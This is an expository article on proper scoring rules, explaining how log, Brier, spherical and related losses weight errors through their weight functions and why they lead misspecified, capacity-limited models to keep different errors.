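# How the choice of proper loss decides which errors a capacity-limited model keeps

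## What a proper loss is and when the choice between them matters

Many models output probabilities. A weather model might give rain tomorrow a 70% chance, and a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Engineers train such models using a loss, a rule that compares the forecast with what happened and returns a number, lower for better forecasts. Training changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reduce the average loss. A proper loss, or proper scoring rule, is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

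The idea of a proper loss comes from meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by reporting a probability they did not believe, and that in 1950 he proposed the squared difference between forecast and outcome. McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956, and infinitely many losses meet it. The true probability is the best forecast under all of them, but they differ in how much they penalize other forecasts, which matters for any model that cannot produce the true probability everywhere.

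### Definitions

Take an outcome y that is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Write η for the true probability that y = 1 and q for the model's forecast. If ℓ(y, q) is the loss, the expected loss is

L(η, q) = η ℓ(1, q) + (1 − η) ℓ(0, q).

The loss is proper if, whatever η is, no forecast has a lower expected loss than q = η. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. With m possible outcomes the forecast becomes a list of probabilities q₁, …, qₘ, and the same definition applies. Three strictly proper losses come up again and again:

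| Loss | Two outcomes | m outcomes, when outcome i occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Log | −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q) | −log qᵢ |
| Brier | (y − q)² | 1 − 2qᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼ² |
| Spherical | −[yq + (1 − y)(1 − q)] / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | −qᵢ / √(Σⱼ qⱼ²) |

Some papers, such as *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004), flip the signs and treat all three as rewards to maximise. For two outcomes, the general Brier formula is also twice (y − q)². Neither convention changes the optimum, and neither does adding a term that depends only on the outcome.

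Suppose the true probability is 0.7. The expected losses of five forecasts, with natural logarithms, are:

| Forecast q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.795 | 0.632 | **0.611** | 0.639 | 0.765 |
| Brier loss | 0.300 | 0.220 | **0.210** | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| Spherical loss | −0.638 | −0.749 | **−0.762** | −0.752 | −0.729 |
| Error rate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
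| Absolute error | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Log, Brier and spherical loss all reach their minimum at 0.7. For Brier loss, *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) proves this by showing that the derivative of the expected loss, 2(q − η), is zero only at q = η and that the second derivative is positive everywhere. For log loss the derivative is (q − η) / (q(1 − q)), which is also negative below η and positive above it.

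In the columns for 0.6 and 0.8, log loss is lower at 0.6, spherical loss is lower at 0.8, and Brier loss is the same at both. So if a model could output only 0.6 or 0.8, its best output would depend on the loss, even though all three losses are strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in ranking persist even with infinite data.

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right after rounding its forecast to yes or no, has no such unique optimum. Its complement, the error rate, is 30% here for every forecast above one half, so forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 score the same. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) classifies the error rate as proper but not strictly proper. Absolute error, |y − q|, is not proper. Its expected value here is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until the forecast q reaches 1. The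 same paper shows that the square is the only proper loss among the powers |y − q|ʳ.

An improper loss leads to the wrong probability however much data there is. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* points out that the distortion can be reversed if it is known and invertible. For example, when η is 0.7, the expected cubed error is smallest at a forecast of about 0.604, and squaring the odds of that forecast recovers the true odds. The true probability can't be recovered from absolute error, because the best forecast is 1 for every η above one half.

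Even a perfect forecaster pays 0.611 in expected log loss at η = 0.7, because the outcome is uncertain. What a forecaster can be blamed for is the excess over that, the regret:

D(η, q) = L(η, q) − L(η, η).

For Brier loss, the regret is (q − η)². For log loss, it is η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A model predicts from an input x, such as today's air pressure or the text so far, and the true probability η(x) varies with x. The model's overall regret is the average over inputs of the regret at each one, D(η(x), q(x)).

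Calibration differs from low regret. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition. Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens about 40% of the time among all inputs that receive a forecast of 0.4, and likewise for every other value. The true probabilities are calibrated, but so are the forecasts of someone who announces the long-run average every day.

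### When every strictly proper loss has the same optimum

A model class is the set of forecasting functions a model can express as its parameters vary. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities, and misspecified if none does. A model can be misspecified because its capacity is limited, meaning it has too few parameters, or too restricted a form, to represent everything the data contain. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) gives the example of a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, which has a single parameter that fixes both its mean and its variance. If the data's mean and variance differ, no Poisson distribution fits both.

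If the model class contains the true η, the same model minimizes every strictly proper loss. Under any such loss, the expected loss at each input is lowest only when q(x) = η(x). A model that matches η(x) at every input therefore has the lowest possible average loss, and any model that misses η(x) on a set of inputs with positive probability has a higher one. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call the choice of loss "largely insignificant" in this case.

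If the class does not contain the truth, the argument fails, because no setting of the parameters is best at every input. Changing a parameter to reduce the error on some inputs increases it on others, and the best trade-off depends on how heavily the loss penalizes each error. The setting with the lowest expected loss, called the best-in-class optimum, can therefore differ from one proper loss to another. For log loss, it is the setting closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) shows that this setting need not be the closest in average absolute distance, even when the class has only two members. Collecting more data generally does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the optimum for the chosen loss.

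How much the choice of loss matters in practice depends on how far the model class is from the true probabilities. In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) measured this with a small simulation. The model was a logistic regression with two inputs, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Sharma fitted it to 20 random datasets, each with 1,500 training examples. In one setting, the true probabilities had exactly the model's form. In the other, Sharma added a sine wave and a product of the two inputs, which the model cannot express.

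| Setting | Training loss | Mean squared error of q against η | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly specified | Log | 0.00035 | 0.505 |
| Correctly specified | Brier | 0.00041 | 0.505 |
| Misspecified | Log | 0.0264 | 0.493 |
| Misspecified | Brier | 0.0253 | 0.500 |

In the correctly specified setting, the two losses gave nearly the same model, and the gap in squared error is smaller than the standard errors. In the misspecified setting, each loss gave the better result on its own measure, by modest margins that were well outside the noise. Switching from log to Brier loss cut the squared error by about 4%, whereas the misspecification had raised it more than sixtyfold, so adding the missing terms to the model would have helped far more than changing the loss. The 4% comes from one simple model on invented data, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Its direction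 fits the finding in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) that the benefit of fitting a model with the score later used to evaluate it grows as the model becomes more misspecified, provided the model is compatible with that score.

Misspecification can also leave a model miscalibrated, even when the loss is proper and the optimisation perfect. Błasiok and colleagues construct a case with a single input x. Half the time, y is 0 and x is uniform between −3 and 1. The other half, y is 1 and x is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability that y is 1 is therefore 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression cannot fit these steps. Its best curve rises through the middle interval, so it forecasts more than one half for some inputs where y is 1 only half the time. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly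 calibrated, but its log loss is higher because it also forecasts 0.5 for inputs below −1 and above 1, where the outcome is certain.

They also prove when this cannot happen. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs (replacing every 0.8 with 0.7, say) would lower its expected loss. Logistic regression cannot make every such relabelling itself, but a decision tree can, because it sorts inputs into groups and gives each group its own number. A tree should therefore come out calibrated once training has made all the easy relabellings.

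### Three ways a model falls short

So far the only obstacle has been the model class. A trained model can also miss the truth because it saw too little data or because its training stopped early. Learning theory separates the three. For any given loss, write R for the expected loss of a model. Then

R(trained model) − R(truth) = [R(best in class) − R(truth)] + [R(best fit to the sample) − R(best in class)] + [R(trained model) − R(best fit to the sample)].

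*Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) gives the usual names for the bracketed terms, in order: approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. A larger model class lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error, since a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its sample. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes Bottou and Bousquet's result that, when computing time is the bottleneck, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it.

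The result about differing optima concerns only approximation error. Two losses can still produce different models when the model class contains the true distribution, but for different reasons that require different remedies.

With too little data, the losses respond differently to the same sampling noise. Jewson observes that many alternatives to log loss would still find the true parameters of a correctly specified model, but would need more data to reach the same precision. If the small gap in the upper half of Sharma's table is real, it is of this kind, and more data would shrink it. Too little data and misspecification can also compound each other. According to *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021), the estimation error of a correctly specified model should shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, under log loss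 and other smooth proper losses. Under misspecification, some of the losses other than log loss no longer reach that rate.

When training is unfinished, the errors that remain depend partly on the size of the loss's gradient during training. If a model converts a raw score into a probability q with the logistic curve, as most classifiers do, Sharma's formula gives a derivative with respect to that score of q − y for log loss and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for Brier loss, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. When the model gives 1% to an event that then happens, the derivative is −0.99 for log loss and about −0.02 for Brier loss. Because the Brier gradient is about fifty times smaller, a short training run may leave this confident mistake in place even though it would be absent at the Brier optimum. Longer training or a better optimiser can fix that, unless the run has settled in a local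 minimum, which Brier loss allows in this set-up.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to tell whether a model lacks the right form or enough training data. Buja and colleagues expected the choice of loss to matter most for rigid models, such as linear ones, and least for flexible ones. But Wessel and colleagues fitted three increasingly flexible kinds of model to UK wind speeds and found that none gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and that changing the loss improved this calibration for all of them. The flexible models may still have lacked the right form, or the training data may have included too few storms. If two losses give different results on real data, that alone is not evidence that the model lacks capacity.

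### A restricted model on which all the losses agree

The converse inference fails too: a model can be badly misspecified and still have the same optimum under every strictly proper loss. The simplest case is a model that must give one answer q to every input. Its expected loss is the average of η(x) ℓ(1, q) + (1 − η(x)) ℓ(0, q) over the inputs. Since q is the same everywhere, the two loss terms come outside the average, which leaves

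η̄ ℓ(1, q) + (1 − η̄) ℓ(0, q) = L(η̄, q),

where η̄ is the average of η(x). This is the expected loss for a single event of probability η̄, and every strictly proper loss has its minimum there at q = η̄. The step works because expected loss is linear in the true probability (strictly, affine), a property that Buja and colleagues use to tell genuine expected losses from other measures of distance.

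Suppose 1% of inputs carry a 90% risk and the rest a 5% risk. A model that can give only one answer forecasts 5.85% for every input under log, Brier and spherical loss alike. This forecast is calibrated but far too low for the high-risk inputs, and switching to another strictly proper loss doesn't change it. Under any of these losses, a language model that ignored its context would likewise give each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text.

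The result also holds for a model that sorts inputs into fixed groups and gives each group one answer, since each group is then a one-answer model of its own. It does not extend to the choice of the groups. When a decision tree's splits are also fitted, log loss and Brier loss lead to different splitting criteria (entropy and the Gini index), and the resulting trees can differ. Proper losses can also have different optima when a parameter moves the forecasts for different inputs together without making them equal, as the slope of a logistic regression does. The average of η then no longer determines the optimum, which depends on how heavily each loss penalizes an error at each level of probability, as described by its weight function.

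## How to read which errors a loss punishes

People with different stakes act on a forecast at different probabilities, c. Any proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the harm that wrong decisions would do to these people. The weights form the loss's weight function, ω(c), which we can use to calculate how heavily the loss penalizes a given error.

### Decisions and thresholds

Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015), in *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, use the example of a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman who expects a storm stays at home. If no storm comes, he loses a day's catch but saves fuel. If he goes out in a storm, he could lose his equipment or his life. A restaurant owner who expects a storm cuts her staff. A missed storm does her little harm, because tourists shelter in her fully staffed restaurant. A false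 alarm hurts her more, because fewer tourists come and she has fewer staff to serve them.

Losses can be scaled so that a false alarm has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c. If the true probability is η, acting on the warning has an expected loss of c(1 − η), and ignoring it has an expected loss of (1 − c)η. Acting has the lower expected loss when η is above c, so c is also the decision threshold, the probability above which this person should act. Elliott and colleagues put the fisherman at 0.25, so a miss is three times as bad for him as a false alarm. They put the restaurant owner at 0.75, so a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. Neither acts on a forecast below 0.25, only the fisherman acts between 0.25 and 0.75, and both act above 0.75.

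The cost to one such person is a loss on the forecast q. It equals c if q is above c and no storm comes, 1 − c if q is at or below c and a storm comes, and zero otherwise. This loss is proper because the true probability always leads to the better action. It is not strictly proper, and neither is the error rate, which is twice this loss when c is one half.

### A proper loss as a sum over thresholds

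A sum of these costs over many people, with any nonnegative weights, is also a proper loss. It is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight, since any forecast other than η then puts somebody on the wrong side of their threshold. Conversely, essentially every proper loss for two outcomes is such a sum. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, found the underlying condition while designing tests in which students report how probable they think each answer is. Savage developed the result in 1971, and in 1989 Schervish proved the most general version, which also covers losses with jumps.

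For a smooth loss the proof takes a few lines. Write ℓ′(1, q) and ℓ′(0, q) for the slopes of the loss as q changes, when the event does and does not happen. Because the loss is proper, the expected loss has zero slope when the forecast equals the true probability. This holds for every true probability, so for every q

q ℓ′(1, q) + (1 − q) ℓ′(0, q) = 0.

Rearranging gives

ℓ′(0, q) / q = −ℓ′(1, q) / (1 − q).

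Call this common value ω(q). It cannot be negative, since the true probability would then be a maximum of the expected loss. Adding the slopes back up gives the loss itself, apart from constants that do not depend on the forecast:

ℓ(0, q) = ∫ c ω(c) dc, over thresholds c from 0 to q,

ℓ(1, q) = ∫ (1 − c) ω(c) dc, over thresholds c from q to 1.

If the event does not happen, everyone whose threshold c is below q has acted on a false alarm, and each incurs a loss of c. If it does happen, everyone whose threshold is above q has failed to act, and each incurs a loss of 1 − c. The factor ω(c) is the weight on people with threshold c.

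The weight function of a loss is the derivative of ℓ(0, q) with respect to q, divided by q. For Brier loss, ℓ(0, q) is q², which gives a weight of 2 at every threshold. For log loss, ℓ(0, q) is −log(1 − q), which gives 1/[q(1 − q)]. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, also express the weight ω(c) as minus the second derivative of L(c, c), the expected loss of a perfect forecaster when the true probability is c. For Brier loss, L(c, c) is c(1 − c), so the weight is again 2.

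In a numerical check, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares rules for combining several forecasts into one. It calculates how far each rule falls short of an ideal forecaster in log loss, first directly from a betting game and then by adding up the extra loss from decisions at every threshold c, weighted by 1/[c(1 − c)]. For simple averaging in one simulated setting, both calculations give 0.0891 bits per round.

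A restricted model usually cannot fit well at every threshold at once, so its fit is a compromise, and the weights ω determine how much each threshold counts. Buja and colleagues point out that such a model may be able to separate the inputs above any given threshold from those below it quite well, but need a different fit for each threshold.

### The weights of common losses

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its weights by the same constant and does not change the optimum. Many tables therefore list a weight of 1 for Brier loss, either because they use half the squared error or because they ignore the factor. Only the shape of ω matters, so the last two columns below give the weight at an extreme threshold divided by the weight at one half.

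| Loss | ω(c) | Relative weight at c = 0.01 | Relative weight at c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | ½[c(1 − c)]^(−3/2) | 127 | 127 |
| Log | 1/[c(1 − c)] | 25 | 25 |
| Brier | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (1 − 2c + 2c²)^(−3/2) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Asymmetric, low thresholds | 1/c | 50 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric, high thresholds | 1/(1 − c) | 0.51 | 50 |

The weight that log loss puts on a threshold c grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. This weight is uniform on the log-odds scale, log[c/(1 − c)], so thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 have the same total weight as those between 0.5 and 0.91. The weight function of spherical loss is bell-shaped and peaks at one half.

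Boosting builds a classifier out of many simple ones, and boosting loss is the proper loss implicit in a common version of it. The weight function of boosting loss is even steeper near 0 and 1 than that of log loss. Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds despite this because its models are flexible enough for the weighting to do little harm.

Elliott and colleagues include the asymmetric losses because the standard ones are all symmetric about one half, and they see no general reason for false alarms and misses to count equally. With weight 1/c, a forecast of q has loss −log q + q − 1 if the event happens and q if it does not. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens has infinite loss, while a forecast of 1 for an event that does not happen has a loss of 1. With weight 1/(1 − c), these two losses swap. The two weights add up to 1/[c(1 − c)], which is the weight for log loss,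 so log loss is the sum of the two asymmetric losses.

Apart from spherical loss, all of these belong to the beta family of Buja and colleagues, which has the weight function

ω(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Ignoring constant factors, α = β = −½ gives boosting loss, α = β = 0 gives log loss, and α = β = 1 gives Brier loss. The weight 1/c has α = 0 and β = 1, and 1/(1 − c) has α = 1 and β = 0. Raising α takes weight away from low thresholds, and raising β takes it away from high ones. If α and β rise together without limit, the weight concentrates at one half and the loss approaches a multiple of the error rate. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens has infinite loss exactly when α is zero or negative.

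*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses this family to score language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. At each step, the agent forecasts the probability that the task will eventually succeed. Besides log and Brier loss, the paper uses α = 2 and β = 4, which gives the weight c(1 − c)³. This weight peaks at c = 0.25, where it is nine times as large as at c = 0.75. The choice of α and β depends on the decisions the forecasts will inform.

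### From weights to regret

The weight function also determines the regret. Putting the two slopes together shows that the expected loss changes with q at the rate (q − η) ω(q). Adding this up from η to q gives

D(η, q) = ∫ |t − η| ω(t) dt, over thresholds t between η and q.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof of this formula and extends it from probabilities to estimates of other quantities.

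A wrong forecast changes the decisions only of people whose threshold t lies between the true probability η and the forecast. Each of them loses |t − η| on average. Suppose the true probability of a storm is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.3. The fisherman, whose threshold is 0.25, stays at home when he should have gone out, and loses 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 on average. The restaurant owner's threshold is outside this range, so she acts as she would have anyway and loses nothing.

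The formula explains why log, spherical and Brier loss rank forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 differently when the true probability is 0.7. Above one half, the weight of log loss rises with the threshold, so the thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8 add more to the expected loss than those between 0.6 and 0.7. The weight of spherical loss falls over the same range, and the weight of Brier loss is constant.

If the error is small enough that ω hardly changes between η and q, the integral simplifies to

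D(η, q) ≈ ½ ω(η) (q − η)².

When the predicted probability is close to the true one, every smooth proper loss behaves like squared error multiplied by half the loss's weight at the true probability. For Brier loss this is exact.

We can compare losses using two errors of the same absolute size, 0.019. In the first, the true probability is 0.001 and the forecast is 0.02. In the second, the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.519. The regrets are as follows, with those for log loss in nats (using natural logarithms).

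| Loss | Truth 0.001, forecast 0.02 | Truth 0.5, forecast 0.519 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 0.0865 | 0.00072 | 120 |
| Weight 1/c | 0.0160 | 0.00035 | 45 |
| Log | 0.0162 | 0.00072 | 22 |
| Brier | 0.00036 | 0.00036 | 1 |
| Weight 1/(1 − c) | 0.00018 | 0.00037 | 0.49 |
| Spherical | 0.00019 | 0.00051 | 0.37 |

Suppose a model had to make one of these two errors, and the two kinds of input were equally common. Minimizing log loss would lead it to make the error near one half, while minimizing spherical loss would lead it to make the one near zero. Under Brier loss, the two errors would be equally bad. If one kind of input were rarer, its error would count for proportionally less.

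The approximation is accurate for the error near one half, where it gives 0.00072 nats for log loss. For the error near zero it gives 0.18 nats, about eleven times the true value, because the weight falls from about 1,000 at a threshold of 0.001 to 51 at 0.02. Near 0 and 1, an error that is small in absolute terms can be far too large for the approximation, so only the full integral is reliable there.

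Log loss also depends on the direction of an error. If the true probability is 0.02, forecasts of 0.001 and 0.039 are both off by 0.019, but their log regrets are 0.041 and 0.0058 nats. In this example, log loss penalizes the underestimate about seven times as heavily as the overestimate, while Brier loss penalizes both equally. The lower forecast leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.001 and 0.02, and log loss gives these more weight than the thresholds between 0.02 and 0.039, where the higher forecast leads to wrong decisions.

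### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

When the outcome is a number, such as next week's deaths from Covid-19, the forecast is a distribution, which can be centred correctly but still be too wide or too narrow. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that many proper losses penalize these two errors unequally. They compared forecasts that stretch the true distribution by some factor with forecasts that shrink it by the same factor.

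Continuous ranked probability (CRP) loss and quadratic loss both generalize Brier loss. CRP loss adds up the Brier loss over every question of the form "will the outcome be at most x?". Quadratic loss applies the Brier formula to the probability density, the height of the forecast curve at each value. CRP loss is lower for the forecast that is too narrow, while quadratic loss is lower for the one that is too wide.

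Under CRP loss and quadratic loss, swapping the forecast and the true distribution leaves the regret unchanged. Stretching both distributions by a factor σ multiplies the regret by σ for CRP loss and by 1/σ for quadratic loss. A forecast with twice the true spread therefore has twice the regret of one with half the true spread under CRP loss, and half the regret under quadratic loss. Spherical loss penalizes the two forecasts equally.

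Under log loss, the shape of the distribution determines whether a forecast that is too wide is penalized more or less than one that is too narrow by the same factor. For normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma distributions, the loss is lower for the forecast that is too wide. With a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation gives a regret of 0.32 nats and halving it gives 0.81, because a narrow forecast assigns very little density to outcomes far from its centre. For the inverse gamma distribution, the loss is lower for the forecast that is too narrow, and for the Cauchy distribution the two losses are equal.

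Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts, where the true distribution need not have the same shape as the forecast. They ranked ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths in US states by log loss and by CRP loss. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under log loss than under CRP loss, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher under CRP loss. Forecasters differ in more than width, so a test on 30 climate models is stronger evidence. Where a model's distribution of monthly maximum temperatures was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and where it was too narrow, they made it too wide. Narrowing lowered the average regret under CRP loss for all 30 models, and widening lowered it under log loss for all 30.

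Because of these asymmetries, the distribution in the training data also may not be the best forecast. If the spread may change after training, and is equally likely to grow or shrink by any given factor, a forecast somewhat wider or narrower than the training distribution generally has a lower expected loss. Whether wider or narrower is better depends on the loss and the shape of the distribution.

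### More than two outcomes

A language model chooses among thousands of possible next words, and with so many outcomes a single weight function over thresholds no longer describes every proper loss. The link with curvature still holds, because Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a theorem of McCarthy and Savage for any finite number of outcomes. Stated for losses, the theorem concerns the expected loss of a perfect forecaster as a function of the true probabilities. Apart from some technical conditions, a loss is strictly proper exactly when this function is strictly concave, meaning its graph curves downwards everywhere, and the expected loss of each fixed forecast is a flat surface that touches the graph at that forecast. The regret is the gap between the flat surface and the graph at the true probabilities.

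With two outcomes, the curvature at each point is one number, ω. With more than two, the curvature also depends on which probabilities the error raises and which it lowers. If the true probabilities are p₁, …, pₘ and the predicted ones are q₁, …, qₘ, the regret under Brier loss is Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)². Under log loss it is approximately ½ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ for small errors, so an error of a given size again adds more regret on an improbable outcome.

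Splitting the forecast into yes-or-no questions also recovers the thresholds for these two losses. The Brier loss for m outcomes is the sum of the two-outcome losses for "is it outcome 1?", "is it outcome 2?" and so on. Log loss splits into the same questions, but asked in order until the answer is yes. Each question has the two-outcome weight function of its loss, but under log loss each forecast after the first is conditional on the earlier answers being no.

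Log loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that happened. If that probability is 50%, the log loss is 0.693 however the forecast divides the other 50%. The Brier loss, however, is 0.375 if the forecast splits the remainder equally between two other outcomes, and 0.5 if it puts all of it on one of them. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits Bernardo with the proof, published in 1979, that with more than two outcomes log loss is essentially the only proper loss with this property.

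The condition of more than two outcomes in *Minimum scoring rule inference* is necessary because, with only two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

Even with this property, the expected log loss depends on the probability the forecast gives to every possible outcome, because each will sometimes occur. But on each occasion the loss is the same whether the remaining probability went to near misses or to absurd alternatives. The property also makes log loss easy to compute when there are too many possible outcomes to list, as with whole sentences. Buchweitz and colleagues cite this as part of the reason language modelling uses log loss almost exclusively.

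They also describe a long-running dispute about the infinite loss a forecast receives when an outcome it gave zero probability occurs. Supporters argue that this loss makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully, however unlikely. Critics reply that forecasters assign arbitrary tiny probabilities just to avoid it.

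## How to work out what a restricted model will get wrong

If we know the true probabilities and the form of a model, we can calculate which parameters minimize its expected loss under any proper loss, and see where the resulting forecasts are wrong. Two kinds of restriction are simple enough to work through by hand. In the first, the model has too few different forecasts, so it must give the same one to inputs with different risks. In the second, its forecasts share a parameter, such as the slope of a logistic regression.

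### Models that must merge groups

Suppose inputs fall into four equally common groups, with true probabilities of 0.001, 0.039, 0.45 and 0.55, and a model can output only three values, so it has to merge two of the groups. It should merge either the low pair (0.001 and 0.039) or the middle pair (0.45 and 0.55), since any other merger has much higher regret under all the losses below. Under each of these losses, the best forecast for a merged pair is its average, which is 0.02 for the low pair and 0.5 for the middle pair, so the losses differ only on which pair to merge.

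| Loss | Average regret within the pair, merging 0.001 and 0.039 | Average regret within the pair, merging 0.45 and 0.55 | Pair the best model merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 0.0548 | 0.0050 | Middle |
| Log | 0.0117 | 0.0050 | Middle |
| Brier | 0.00036 | 0.0025 | Low |
| Spherical | 0.00019 | 0.0035 | Low |

Entries can be compared only within a row, because multiplying a loss by a constant rescales its whole row. The best model under log loss separates the 0.1% and 3.9% groups but gives the 45% and 55% groups the same forecast. The best model under Brier loss separates the 45% and 55% groups but forecasts 2% for both low-risk groups, which is twenty times the true risk for one and about half the true risk for the other.

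The reason is the shape of each loss's minimum risk, L(c, c), the expected loss of a perfect forecaster when the true probability is c. For log loss the minimum risk is the entropy, −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c). For Brier loss it is c(1 − c), the Gini index. A model that separates two equally common groups has an expected loss equal to the average height of this curve at their two probabilities. A model that merges them has an expected loss equal to the height of the curve at their average. The curve bends downwards, so the second number is larger, and the difference is the regret from merging. For the low pair under log loss it is

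0.09804 − ½(0.00791 + 0.16475) = 0.0117.

The more sharply the curve bends, the larger the difference. The curvature is the weight function ω, and for two groups at a distance d on either side of their average m, the regret is approximately ½ ω(m) d². For Brier loss it is exactly d², so the regret is larger for the middle groups, which are further apart. For log loss, the curve is the entropy, whose curvature is 4 at one half and 51 at 0.02. The regret is therefore larger for the low groups, even though they are closer together.

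How common the groups are also matters, because each regret is weighted by the share of inputs it affects. The best model would merge the low pair if those two groups together made up less than a certain share of inputs, which is about 30% for log loss and about 87% for Brier loss.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the general version of this calculation. It splits a model's expected loss into three parts: a calibration loss, an irreducible loss that even a perfect forecaster has, and a grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities. Under Brier loss, the grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same forecast, and under log loss it is their average KL divergence from their mean.

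Every model in the table above is perfectly calibrated, so all its regret is grouping loss, which no calibration test would detect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a cancer classifier whose forecast of 60% is calibrated, although among the patients who receive it, everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. The true probabilities are usually unknown, but we can find a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing the inputs that share a forecast into regions and comparing their outcome frequencies. If a forecast of 0.7 covers two equally common regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01 under Brier loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method and found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data.

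The four-group model has a hard limit of three values. Sometimes the limit is softer, and a model can make further distinctions by using more resources. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares log and Brier loss in this case. Log loss gives a larger reward for every distinction, because the curvature of the entropy is at least 4 everywhere and that of the Gini index is always 2. If learning takes the same resources under both losses, the paper concludes that training with log loss gives forecasts at least as useful for any later decision. But this result depends on the scale of the losses. If we triple the Brier loss, its curvature becomes 6, which exceeds that of the entropy for probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79, and the comparison no longer holds. Scale also matters when engineers add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, because multiplying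 the loss by a constant then changes the optimum.

### Models with a shared slope

A logistic regression with inputs xⱼ and coefficients θⱼ forecasts

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ)).

At any one input, the expected loss changes with q at the rate (q − η) ω(q), and q changes with θⱼ at the rate q(1 − q) xⱼ. At the optimum, the product of these two rates must average zero over the inputs, or a small change in θⱼ would reduce the loss. So for every coefficient

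E[(η − q) ω(q) q(1 − q) xⱼ] = 0.

This is the first-order condition. It requires the residuals η − q to average to zero after each is multiplied by xⱼ and by ω(q) q(1 − q). Buja and colleagues give the sample version, with the outcome y in place of η.

The factor ω(q) q(1 − q) is the only part of the condition that depends on the loss. The last two columns give its size at an extreme forecast relative to its size at a forecast of one half.

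| Loss | ω(q) q(1 − q) | Relative size at q = 0.01 | Relative size at q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | ½[q(1 − q)]^(−1/2) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier | 2q(1 − q) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Spherical | q(1 − q)(1 − 2q + 2q²)^(−3/2) | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Weight 1/c | 1 − q | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Weight 1/(1 − c) | q | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The weight function of log loss is 25 times as large at 0.01 as at one half, but the factor multiplying each residual is constant here. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so changing a coefficient hardly moves an extreme forecast, and this exactly cancels the extra weight. Brier loss has no extra weight near 0 and 1, so a residual at a forecast of 1% has only 4% of the influence of an equal residual at 50%, and that influence approaches zero as forecasts approach 0 or 1.

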